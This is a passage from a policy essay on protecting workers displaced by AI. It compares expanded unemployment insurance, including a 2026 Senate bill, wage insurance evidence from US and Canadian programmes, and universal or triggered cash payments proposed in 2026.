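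The system is also thinly funded. States are supposed to build up reserves in good years to spend in bad ones, as the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the unions, explains in *Unemployment Insurance Holding the Line*. But the taxes that fund those reserves apply only to the first part of each worker's pay. Federal law sets the minimum at $7,000 a year, and the median state taxed the first $14,000 in 2025, according to the institute. Only 18 states tie the amount to average wages. Washington State, which has generous benefits, taxes the first $72,800.

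California funds unemployment insurance by taxing employers on only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, the minimum under federal rules. An employer there is therefore taxed on the same amount for a programmer earning $150,000 as for a part-time cashier. It would be hard to raise the programmer's benefit without raising that limit. California entered 2025 owing the federal government about $20 billion for benefits it had paid during the pandemic, and many other states had smaller reserves than the Department of Labor recommends for a recession.

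Specialists have long known about these problems. Edwards dates the system's financial decline to the 1970s and its growing stinginess to the 1980s. A supporter of an earlier reform bill noted, in statements published by the Senate Finance Committee (2023), that bipartisan commissions recommended reforms in 1980 and 1996. *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (2026), from the workers' rights advocacy group NELP, describes the consequences of waiting. In March 2020 new claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, almost ten times the previous record, and by then it was too late for a thorough reform.

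### The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act

Most of Congress's early bills on AI and work did not address benefits. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills between March 2025 and March 2026, aimed mainly at better data and more training. On October 23, 2026, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren proposed a much broader plan, which the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes as an expansion of Wyden's earlier unemployment insurance bill.

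The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would set national minimum standards, which states would have to meet by January 2028:

- Every state would offer at least 26 weeks of benefits.
- The weekly benefit would be at least 75% of average pay in the worker's best recent quarter, up to the state's cap.
- The cap could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.
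- People looking for part-time work could qualify, and those who took some part-time work could keep more of their benefit.

In a state where the average wage is $1,500 a week, the cap would be at least $1,000. Joe would get $750 a week instead of $500. The programmer would get $1,000, which is much more than Florida's $275 but only 35% of her pay. Only people earning up to about $69,000 a year would get the full 75%.

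The bill also has the federal government pay the whole cost of extended benefits and changes the triggers that start them. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. Under the predecessor bill, described in the Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), an extra 13 weeks would have started when the state or national rate averaged 5.5% over three months, or when the national rate rose half a point above its lowest three-month average of the previous year. The extension would have grown in steps, reaching 52 weeks on top of the regular 26 when unemployment reached 8.5%.

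Triggers like these suit a recession better than a slow loss of jobs to AI. In a labour force of about 170 million, half a percentage point of unemployment is 850,000 people. That is six times the number of AI-related job cuts Challenger counted in the first eleven months of 2026, and many of the workers cut will have found new jobs. A claims handler whose occupation is vanishing while national unemployment stands at 4% would get only the ordinary 26 weeks of benefits.

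The bill proposes Transition Wages for that worker, a payment for people displaced by AI who retrain. Blake says it would last up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a Roll Call report of income support for up to two years. A separate jobseeker's allowance would go to gig workers and others the regular system doesn't cover. In the 2025 bill, this allowance was $250 a week for 26 weeks, and new entrants to the labour force could claim it.

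The higher standards would cost states money, and the bill's table of contents has no section on the taxable wage base. Wyden has proposed a separate tax on data centre operators to help pay for worker assistance. Blake judged in October that the package was unlikely to become law because it would have to pass a Republican-controlled committee.

### Where the insurance stops

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published two days before the bill, recommends much the same reforms: larger and longer benefits, more uniform eligibility and easier access for claimants. It also recommends changing employers' incentives, since a firm can keep its tax rate down by contesting its former workers' claims. But the institute is wary of a separate programme for AI, partly because it would be hard to decide who qualifies. Transition Wages would have the same problem unless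 its test of displacement were very loose. Congress could also let such a programme lapse, as it did with aid for workers displaced by trade.

Equitable Growth, a Washington research group that also favours a stronger safety net, doubts that repairing unemployment insurance will be enough. Its paper *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that the system was designed to replace income temporarily and steady the economy in downturns, not to help workers move from a shrinking industry into a different one. The group's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* adds that uncertainty about the scale of displacement does not excuse failing to help workers now.

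Suppose benefits for the household in the earlier calculation rise from $1,600 a month to $3,000, or 75% of its old take-home pay, and last for all 18 months of the long spell. At a γ of 2, and ignoring the contributions that fund them, the higher benefits reduce the harm from 84 months of normal consumption to 45. That is less than the 57 months for the household that could borrow freely, because benefits don't have to be paid back. Most of the remaining harm, 39 of the 45 months, comes from the lower wage in the next job, after the benefits have stopped.

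## The case that the lasting harm is lower pay, and wage insurance

Better benefits do not reduce those 39 months of harm, and savings help only a little, because a pay cut can last until retirement and most savings would cover it for only a few months. Supporters of wage insurance conclude that governments have protected workers against the smaller loss but not the larger one.

In *The Case for Wage Insurance*, LaLonde (2007) focused mainly on people who had spent many years at one employer, because their next jobs often pay far less. Litan argued in *Wage insurance*, a 2015 essay for Brookings, that the income people lose by taking a lower-paid job can easily exceed what they lose while unemployed.

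The reasoning resembles the usual advice to pay for a broken window yourself and insure the house against fire. Kling (2006), in *Fundamental restructuring of unemployment insurance*, took this reasoning furthest by pairing insurance against lower wages with accounts that temporarily replace lost earnings. That combination suits Ruth, who can cover the gap between jobs herself, much better than Joe, who can't.

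Wage insurance also pays according to what each worker has lost, an amount nobody knows on the day of the layoff. *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) estimates that displaced workers lose an average of 18% of their earlier earnings, but 42% end up earning more than they would have in the old job. Equal payments to everyone laid off would give a lot of money to that 42%.

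### Why nobody sells it

Private companies sell almost no wage insurance. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, suggest two reasons. Workers can't pledge their future earnings as collateral, so it is hard to finance a payout now against what they will earn later. And people who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy it, the same problem that keeps companies from selling unemployment insurance.

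There are probably other reasons too. An insurer can't easily tell whether someone took a lower-paid job because they couldn't find a better one or because it was closer to home, so customers have some control over the size of their claims. AI adds the risk of many claims at once. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that claims on social insurance surge when contributions shrink. A government can borrow to get through such a year, but a private insurer might fail.

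*Robots took most jobs insurance*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a private market that could avoid some of these problems. A fund would split each share it holds into two claims. One would become the whole share if labour force participation collapsed by a certain date, and otherwise the other would. If investors thought a collapse had a 10% chance, a worker might pay about $10 for a claim that would turn into a $100 share. Nobody could exploit private knowledge of their own job, because the payout depends on a national statistic. But a claims handler whose occupation vanished while most people kept working would get nothing, and Joe has no spare money to buy the claims.

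### What each design choice does

If a scheme covers a share φ (phi) of the gap between the old wage w₀ and a lower new wage w, the worker's total pay is:

w + φ(w₀ − w)

If wage insurance covered half the gap between Joe's old and new pay, a $600 job would bring him $800 a week and an $800 job would bring him $900. Each offer is worth more, so he has reason to search harder. He also has less reason to turn down the $600 job, because holding out for the better one now gains him $100 a week instead of $200. Both effects get him back to work sooner, but the second could leave him in a worse job.

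A larger share of the gap strengthens both effects. At 75%, the two jobs would bring him $900 and $950, so he would hardly care which one he got. A cap on payments limits the cost and affects who benefits. *Insuring America’s Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) notes that a high share with a low cap does most for low earners with steep losses, while a low share with a high cap favours people on higher salaries.

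Most wage insurance proposals would pay benefits for two years. Litan would start the two years when the worker becomes unemployed, so each week of searching uses up a week of cover. Longer payments would cover more of the loss but weaken the incentive to move on to a better job.

The American trade programme's $50,000 limit on the new salary created a sharp cut-off. A worker who used to earn $60,000 would get $5,000 a year at a new salary of $50,000 and nothing at $50,100. Hyman and colleagues found no sign of workers bunching around that limit. A larger problem with using the same limit for AI job losses is that it excludes well-paid office workers. A programmer whose salary fell from $150,000 to $110,000 would have received nothing.

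The programme also required workers to be at least 50, on the theory that retraining does less for older people. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) finds that the success rate of federal retraining does decline with age, but gradually, from about 65% for people in their early twenties to 53% for those aged 50 to 54 and 50% by age 60. Such a gradual decline is a weak case for a cutoff at 50. Brainard and colleagues wanted no age limit because mid-career workers can suffer large losses too.

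They would have required at least two years in the old job and full-time work both before and after the layoff. Without the full-time rule, a worker could halve her hours and have the scheme replace half the lost pay. But the rule also excludes people who wanted full-time work and could find only part-time work.

Requiring proof of what caused the layoff may do the most damage. Hyman and colleagues report that trade investigators needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of imports from those of automation, even though they could subpoena company records. The department assigned cases to investigators at random, and whether a group of workers qualified depended in important part on which investigator it got. An AI programme would have to make the same distinction to identify layoffs caused by automation.

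### A payment worked by hand

Suppose the trade programme had covered a 52-year-old bookkeeper who earned $1,200 a week. Her state benefits ended after 26 weeks, and 13 weeks later she found a job at $900 a week, or $46,800 a year.

Her new wage is $300 a week lower, so she would receive half the difference, $150 a week. The two years began when her benefits ended, which leaves her 91 weeks of cover. At $150 a week she would be due $13,650, but the $10,000 cap would stop the payments in the 67th week. Brainard and colleagues proposed a cap of $10,000 a year, so over the same 91 weeks she would get the full $13,650.

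If the pay cut lasted ten years, it would cost her $156,000, of which the trade programme would cover about 6%. For the household in the earlier calculation, covering half the pay gap for two years would bring in $300 a month, or $7,200 in all. At a γ of 2, that would remove about 2.3 of the 39 months of harm from lower pay, also about 6%. Covering half the gap for the rest of the worker's career would cost $66,600.

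Wage insurance, as usually proposed, would replace little of the lasting loss in pay that motivates it. Supporters say its main benefits are a faster return to work and a chance to learn on the job. Brainard and colleagues proposed two years of payments because they thought most on-the-job training happens in that period.

### The American programme for workers over 50

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, helped people who had lost their jobs to imports. Workers or their representatives petitioned the Department of Labor, and if it approved the petition, everyone the plant laid off in the relevant period could claim assistance. They got retraining and, while they stayed in it, up to three years of extended unemployment benefits.

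Congress added wage insurance for older workers as a pilot in 2002. At first they had to find a new job within 26 weeks, and only 288 people enrolled in 2003. After Congress relaxed the rules in 2009, more than 30,000 workers received payments through 2021, averaging about $5,600 each.

Hyman and colleagues used the age limit to measure the programme's effect. Workers just over and just under 50 at the same plant are much alike, and none can choose their date of birth. If employment jumps at exactly 50, something that begins at that age must be the cause.

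Wage insurance begins at 50, but federal disability benefits also become easier to get at that age, which draws some people out of work. The researchers therefore used a comparison group of workers whose petitions the department had denied, who faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance. They subtracted the change at 50 in that group from the change among approved workers. In all, they tracked 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms.

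Two years after the layoff, employment among approved workers was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age limit than just below it, while among denied workers it was 7.7 points lower. The difference, about 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of being eligible. The effect ranged from 8 to 17 points over the first two years and was close to zero by the end of the fourth. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, not counting the wage insurance payments. That is 27% of the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify.

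About two-thirds of that gain came from spending more time employed. Eligible workers found their first new job about three months sooner, after an average of five quarters instead of six, though the margin of error for that difference runs from about 3 to 23 weeks. They were no more likely to have found a job within the four years.

Their starting pay was no lower either, which is surprising if wage insurance makes people less choosy. Their pay probably held up because offers get worse the longer someone is out of work, so finding a job sooner offset the effect of accepting lower offers.

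These results support wage insurance mainly because the programme shortened the time between jobs, whereas the argument for it is about lower pay. Reemployed workers just too young to qualify started their new jobs on about 62% of their old earnings, and the small improvement for eligible workers was not statistically significant. Apart from the temporary payments, the programme did little to reduce the pay cut, though there was some sign of higher pay among those in work, mostly in the fourth year.

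### Whether it paid for itself

Hyman and colleagues calculate that wage insurance saved or raised $10,818 for the government per eligible worker, slightly over half through lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest through extra tax. It cost about $2,970 in payments and $149 in administration. On those figures, the government gained about $7,700 per eligible worker after costs while also making workers better off, which is rare for a programme aimed at adults.

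Roughly half the estimated effect comes from the drop in employment among denied workers, so the result depends on whether employment among approved workers would have dropped as much without wage insurance. Disability rules loosen again at 55, when wage insurance doesn't change, and approved workers' employment fell by a similar amount at that age, which is good supporting evidence that it would have. Using approved workers alone gives a smaller effect but still a net saving.

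The main sample also covers only about half of the approved petitions, those from firms whose workers seemed most likely to use the programme. The estimated four-year earnings gain ranges from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on how this restriction is set. The researchers' own model of job search predicts only about half the reduction in time out of work that they measured.

Their calculation also counts each week that someone returns to work sooner as a week of benefits saved. That is reasonable for trade workers on long extended benefits, but someone whose state benefits ended after 26 weeks costs the fund nothing in month ten. Without the benefit savings, the extra tax alone would still cover the programme's costs. If the earnings gain were also only half as large, the government would lose a little less than $1,000 per eligible worker. That is still cheap, but it is too much to promise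 that a national scheme would pay for itself.

The effect of wage insurance also depends on what workers would have done without it. Those under 50 could keep their extended benefits only by training, which delays a return to work. Hyman and colleagues simulated a programme with just 26 weeks of benefits and found that the effect on time out of work shrank by at most 7%. But *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, found that wage insurance and trade-related training may have similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings. If so, the main advantage of wage insurance over training is that people return to work sooner.

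The programme had few beneficiaries left to defend it when Congress let it lapse in July 2022. It had served only 21,286 people in 2021, compared with around 200,000 a year after the 2008 recession. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for, and recommends that any successor for workers who lose jobs to AI act faster and avoid a complicated approval process.

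### Why a Canadian trial found much less

In the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project tested wage insurance in five Canadian cities by offering a random sample of displaced workers 75% of the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years. Random assignment is usually more reliable than comparing people on either side of an age cutoff, and the offer was more generous than the American one. Yet the effects were modest, with Brainard and colleagues reporting that the offer shortened unemployment by 4.4%, compared with an American estimate of about 17%. For Joe, 4.4% would be about six days off his 20 weeks.

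The most convincing explanation is that Canadian workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few of them collected the supplement, and in the evaluators' survey, the main obstacle was finding suitable full-time work in time. More than 30% of the eligible Americans who returned to work took longer than 26 weeks, so the same rule would have excluded them. The deadline had already kept enrolment tiny in the American pilot.

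Germany offered displaced workers aged 50 or over half the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30% in the second, but they had to apply before starting the new job. Few applied, even after researchers sent information about the scheme to some of those eligible, and the estimates of its effect were too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Another Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project, gave people a year to find full-time work and paid half the difference between their earnings and a fixed benchmark. It raised employment and covered its own cost, much as the American programme seems to have done.

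The deadline probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two results. The Canadian sample was small. The Americans were older and had longer service than typical displaced workers, and most came from firms in the middle of mass layoffs, so they had more to gain from a subsidy. The effect on an average displaced worker may well lie between the two results.

### Proposals from 2001 to 2026

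Economists have proposed wage insurance in the United States since the 1980s. Lori Kletzer and Robert Litan put forward an influential version in 2001, when the worry was foreign trade. By 2005 the worry was the offshoring of office work, and Brainard and colleagues proposed covering displaced workers whatever the cause. They reasoned that most displacement has causes other than trade, such as new technology and shifts in demand, and that the cause makes little difference to the worker.

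They estimated that covering half the gap between old and new pay for two years would have a net cost of $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker. That is around $6 billion at today's prices. A higher federal unemployment tax, shared between employers and employees, could pay for it. For 2003, a year of high unemployment, the estimates ranged from $1.4 billion for the least generous version to $7 billion for the most generous. Unemployment insurance cost $42.4 billion that year.

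AI could make those figures much too low. If it doubled both the number of displaced workers and their average pay cut, the cost would roughly quadruple before caps, to about $24 billion a year.

President Obama proposed a national wage insurance scheme in 2016, but Congress did not pass it. The Upjohn Institute's *President Obama Proposes Wage Insurance Program* explains that supporters say "insurance" because they want a social insurance scheme, not an income transfer. Under such a scheme, a worker earning $600 a week could get a $200 supplement because she used to earn $1,000, while a colleague on the same pay gets nothing because he never did. Litan concedes that the idea offers little to people who have always worked in low-paid jobs, and would rely on education and training to help them.

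The idea has come back with AI. In autumn 2026, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposed it as "transition insurance," with new details and cost estimates. His 2015 version would have covered half the lost pay, up to $200 a week, for people who had held their old job for at least a year. A small increase in the federal unemployment tax on employers would have funded it. He expected it to cost several billion dollars in an ordinary year and several times as much in a severe recession.

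*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), from the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes that the federal government replace part of the pay cut for workers above a certain age whom AI has displaced. It does not specify the age, the share, the cap or the duration. To fund this along with better training and unemployment insurance, the plan would tax dividends and capital gains more like wages, raising about $40 billion a year. It would also end the rule that wipes out tax on investment gains when the owner dies, which could raise more than $200 billion over a decade. That ought to be enough money, but limiting wage insurance to job losses from AI would require proof that AI was the cause, a problem the trade programme also had.

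AI companies and politicians have also shown interest in wage insurance. The Job's *Economic Stabilizers* reports that Anthropic's policy framework includes it among the remedies for a milder rise in unemployment. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, now runs a $500 million fund for workers affected by AI. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, she talks about asking governors to test pay supplements for people who take lower-paid jobs.

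### Objections and replies

Wage insurance pays nothing to people who are out of work. Joe would still have to pay rent for nineteen weeks before his $100 a week began. Among American workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade and were just too young for wage insurance, about a fifth had not found any job four years after the layoff. Those who were eligible were no more likely to have found one. Supporters mostly accept this and want wage insurance in addition to unemployment benefits. Horwitz and Moller would expand both.

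Unemployment benefits let people take longer to choose a job, while wage insurance rewards them for choosing quickly. Which is better depends on whether a longer search leads to a better job, and the evidence on that conflicts.

The American evidence gives little support to the fear, which Litan attributes to some Democrats, that wage insurance would push people into low-paid jobs too quickly. Eligible workers joined firms about as large and long-established as those that hired other workers, and they changed jobs no more often. Hyman and colleagues could also rule out even small falls in the typical pay of the firms that hired eligible workers.

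But the same evidence weakens one of the main arguments for wage insurance. Litan and others hoped that a temporary pay supplement would help people train on the job and move into growing industries. Most of the trade workers changed industry, but eligible workers were no more likely to do so than ineligible ones, and their pay didn't grow faster afterwards. Younger workers might respond differently, since they have more years to use a new skill.

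Employers could also capture some of the money by offering lower wages. If the government covers half of any pay cut, an offer that is $100 lower costs the applicant only $50. This was unlikely in the trade programme, because fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment claimants were eligible and employers didn't know which ones. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), by the same researchers, warns that a larger scheme might lead employers to lower their offers. Paying the worker directly helps, since an employer who wrongly assumes an applicant is eligible and offers less loses them to a rival. But employers would usually be right to assume eligibility in an occupation where AI had displaced most of the applicants.

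The hardest case for wage insurance is one in which comparable jobs disappear. It still works as its supporters intended if other jobs exist at lower pay. But if there are few jobs at any wage, it has little to supplement, and an insured worker who searches harder may take a job that someone else would have got. Litan admits that wage insurance works less well in recessions, but argues that even then employers have vacancies that people would train for at lower pay. Hyman and colleagues found no significant difference in its effects between counties with high and low unemployment. That is encouraging, but the programme they studied was too small to use up a county's vacancies.

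Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes two tiers of support. If AI raises unemployment only briefly, displaced workers would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If jobs stay scarce across the economy, the emphasis would shift from getting people back to work to guaranteeing them an income.

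## The case for cash payments to everyone

A freelance translator whose clients have switched to AI gets nothing from regular unemployment insurance. Most wage insurance schemes would exclude her too, because she has no old salary to compare with a new one. A claims handler whose hours fall from 40 a week to 25 hasn't lost a job, and neither has a graduate who can't find a first one. AI could cost each of them much of their income, and a monthly payment to every adult would reach them all. It would also avoid the need to decide what caused each loss, which proved difficult in the trade programme.

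Cash payments to everyone also help sooner after a job loss than unemployment benefits do. Joe, who has a week's savings, has to claim unemployment benefits, wait for a decision and hope that his old employer doesn't contest the claim. A payment that he already gets every month continues after he loses his job. It also continues after he takes a job at lower pay, when unemployment benefits stop. Because he keeps the payment whether or not he works, it has a liquidity effect but no moral hazard, although the taxes that fund it may discourage work.

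### Permanent, triggered and one-off payments

A permanent basic income helps households the most but is also the most expensive option. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, a little under half of current federal spending. A levy on wages that covered the whole cost would take about a quarter of all wages.

Suppose the household in the earlier calculation has one adult, who gets the $1,000 and pays a 25% levy on the $4,000 wage. While the worker keeps the old job, the household breaks even. If the wage falls to $3,400, the levy falls to $850 but the payment doesn't change, so the household loses $450 a month instead of $600. While the worker is unemployed, the household gets an extra $1,000 a month and pays no levy. In the long spell with a γ of 2, the harm falls from 84 months of normal consumption to 43, about the same as with the 18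 months of much higher unemployment benefits. Much of the improvement comes from replacing a quarter of the lost pay for the rest of the worker's career, which wage insurance as usually proposed would not do. The drawback is that the levy takes a quarter of every extra dollar anyone earns.

A triggered payment costs little in good years, but it reaches people somewhat more slowly than a permanent one, and somebody has to choose the statistic that starts it.

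A one-off grant gives households a buffer before a layoff. A grant of $12,000 per adult would cost as much as one year of the basic income. If the household still had the money when its unemployment benefits ended, spending it over the next twelve months would reduce the harm by 24 months of normal consumption. But the grant might arrive years before the layoff, and the household might have spent it by then.

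### What the 2026 proposals would pay

Alex Bores, a New York politician who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, proposed a triggered payment called the AI Dividend while running for Congress. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes him comparing it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, lists three possible triggers:

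- a sustained fall in the share of adults who are working or looking for work
- falling or stagnant wages in the sectors AI affects
- rapid productivity growth from AI without matching growth in jobs

Part of the money would come from a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies meter and charge for. Companies would also lose some tax write-offs for AI that replaces workers. The government would receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, in the leading AI firms. If a share trades at $100 and the fixed price is $300, the warrant pays off only if the share price more than triples. At $500, the government would make $200 a share. Bores wants the fund to have the most money when AI companies have been very successful at replacing workers. But AI could displace many workers while competition keeps the companies' profits low, and then the warrants might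 pay nothing.

The revenue would fund payments to households, training programmes and government oversight of AI. Bores does not specify the size of the payments or the threshold for the triggers, so we cannot say what Joe would get or when.

Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and put the shares in a public fund. His office estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Columbia Gorge News puts it at about $1,045. The payments would need no trigger, but Joe would get only $20 a week, compared with $500 from unemployment insurance. A family of four would get about $350 a month. The fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth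 fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so the cash would have to come from company dividends or another source.

In April 2026 OpenAI published *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, which includes a Public Wealth Fund that would distribute cash to citizens, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era* (2026). Cash, training and wage insurance would also expand automatically when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds", which the summary doesn't specify. OpenAI also proposes shifting taxes from labour towards capital and the gains from AI. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) notes that the top federal rate is 20% on capital gains and 37% on labour income, so a shift of income from workers to shareholders would shrink the tax base just as more people needed help. OpenAI gives no figure for what a household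 would receive, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

Anthropic (2026) sorts its proposals into three tiers by unemployment rate. At around 5%, it would extend the investment accounts that the federal government now seeds at birth to young adults entering the workforce and workers in exposed occupations, with a path to covering all working-age adults. At around 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people who have exhausted their benefits or have searched unsuccessfully for a first job. It lists universal basic income only as an option for the third tier, in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. It gives no amounts. Possible funding sources include higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, and the company says it is willing to pay its share.

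The accounts are the closest of these ideas to a one-off grant, but Anthropic concedes that they would not cushion near-term job losses. The federal government puts $1,000 into a newborn's account. At 5% growth a year, that becomes about $2,400 by the time the child turns 18, or less than three weeks of Joe's spending. Anthropic would let people withdraw money for retraining, relocation and other costs of changing jobs. The account would count as liquid wealth only if those costs included rent and groceries.

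A bill to tax AI tokens is also before Congress, but it would not fund cash payments. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on August 6. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they process or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, those rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%. The unemployment measure also counts people who have given up looking because they think there are no jobs. All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, mainly for grants to create jobs in fields such as housing and child care. A household would get a wage if one of its members were hired, but no payment otherwise.

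The sponsors may have chosen to fund jobs because the same money, split among all adults, would give each person very little. At 3%, every $100 billion of taxable revenue would raise $3 billion, which could employ 50,000 people at a cost of $60,000 each or give every adult $11 a year. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI models, to be "redistributed in some way". A 3% tax would need more than $100 trillion of revenue, close to the world's annual output, to give every adult $1,000 a month. Cash payments would also leave firms' decisions about automation unchanged, whereas a token tax would make replacing workers slightly more expensive.

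### What people did with $1,000 a month

The largest recent American trial of cash payments began in November 2020. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes averaging about $29,900. Two nonprofits gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years and gave the rest $50 a month. The recipients could spend the money on anything and kept it whether or not they worked.

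People who received the payments worked a little less. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments reduced labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' other income fell by about $1,800 a year compared with the control group's. Their partners also worked less, so the household's other income fell by 29 cents for each dollar it received. Most of the freed time went to leisure. Spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. The jobs people found were no better, and the results rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents.

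Recipients spent most of the money. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that spending rose by at least $310 a month, with the largest increases in food, rent and transport. After adjusting for people's tendency to under-report their spending, they estimate that 56 to 74 cents of each dollar went to consumption.

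Recipients kept very little of the money in the bank. The median household had about $450 in its accounts at enrollment, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. The payments raised the average balance by $930 in the second year and about $800 at the end of the third, but neither increase was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. An extra $800 would last Joe less than a week. By the end of the third year, each recipient had received about $34,000 more than a member of the control group. Debts also rose slightly, mostly from car loans, so the estimated effect on net worth was close to zero.

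The money still gave some protection. Recipients' spending became steadier, and their highest balance during the three years was $2,369 higher than the control group's. Many built up savings and then used them. One mother of four drew on hers whenever her husband's seasonal work stopped. While the payments last, the monthly $1,000 is itself a cushion, so a household needs less in the bank. When the payments end, the household loses that cushion. By the third year, recipients no longer rated their financial health higher than the control group did, perhaps partly because they knew the money was about to stop.

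Households tend to spend part of a one-off payment quickly and the rest more slowly. In a randomised experiment in France, *Five Facts about MPCs* (Boehm, Fize and Jaravel, 2025) found that households spent 23% of a cash-like transfer within a month, nearly all of it in the first three weeks. They spent 61% when the money came on a card that expired after three weeks. Spending from the American stimulus payments of 2020 followed a similar path. *Income, Liquidity, and the Consumption Response to the 2020 Economic Stimulus Payments* (Baker, Farrokhnia and colleagues, 2023) found that it levelled off at 25 to 30 cents per dollar over three months, though many shops and restaurants were closed. But *Economic Impact Payments and Household Spending During the Pandemic* found that households with less liquid wealth spent more of their payment, so the people who most need a buffer would probably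 keep the least of a grant.

Other trials give a mixed picture of the effect on work. *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2024) studied payments averaging about $500 a month to 695 low-income households in Compton, California, over two years. According to Vivalt and colleagues' summary, income from other sources and consumption both fell moderately, and the fall in consumption is hard to reconcile with the OpenResearch trial. Payments of $400 a month in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and $333 a month to new mothers in four cities, both much smaller than OpenResearch's, had no detectable effect on employment.

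These trials provide only limited evidence about displaced workers. OpenResearch did not select people who had just lost a job, and 58% of its participants were employed at the start. Few of them resembled a 50-year-old claims handler with a mortgage and 20 years at one firm, who might save more of the money or need all of it for fixed bills. The closest evidence is that recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer, which fits the Austrian finding that severance pay lengthens the job search without leading to noticeably better jobs. The trial also can't show what would happen if everyone received the money. Donors paid for it, so nobody's taxes rose, and 1,000 recipients spread across 19 counties were too few to affect rents or wages.

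### Cost, size and effects on work

Universal cash payments are an expensive way to reach displaced workers. About 7.2 million Americans were unemployed in October 2026, fewer than 3% of adults. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about $450,000 a year for each unemployed person, who would get $12,000 of it. Even at 10% unemployment, only about 6% of the money would go to the unemployed.

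Supporters can reply that the gross cost is misleading. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax breaks even, and if they lose their job, the payroll deductions stop when their wages do. The tax system then targets the money based on what people earn, so nobody has to establish why they lost their jobs. This is a good answer to the charge of waste, but it depends on Congress raising the taxes as well as sending the cheques.

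The payments are also small for the people with the largest losses. At $1,000 a month, Joe would get about $4,600 over his 20 weeks, less than half of the $10,000 he could get from unemployment insurance. A programmer who used to earn $150,000 a year would get 8% of that salary. A basic income that replaced unemployment insurance would therefore leave many displaced workers worse off, but most of the 2026 proposals would keep or expand existing benefits. Anthropic argues that when displacement lasts for years, benefits should converge on a common floor, because paying people according to what they once earned becomes harder to justify.

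The effect on work looks like a weaker objection, at least before counting the taxes that fund the payments. If households earn 29 cents less for each dollar they receive, and the government would have taxed those earnings at 20%, each dollar of cash costs the government another 6 cents. An extra dollar of unemployment benefit for Joe costs it another 28 to 56 cents, depending on how much benefits lengthen unemployment. But the trials don't measure the effect of the taxes, and a 25% levy on wages could discourage far more work than the payments do. Taxing AI companies instead would avoid some of that effect, but a token tax of 2% or 3% would raise far too little.

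### Triggers that fire late

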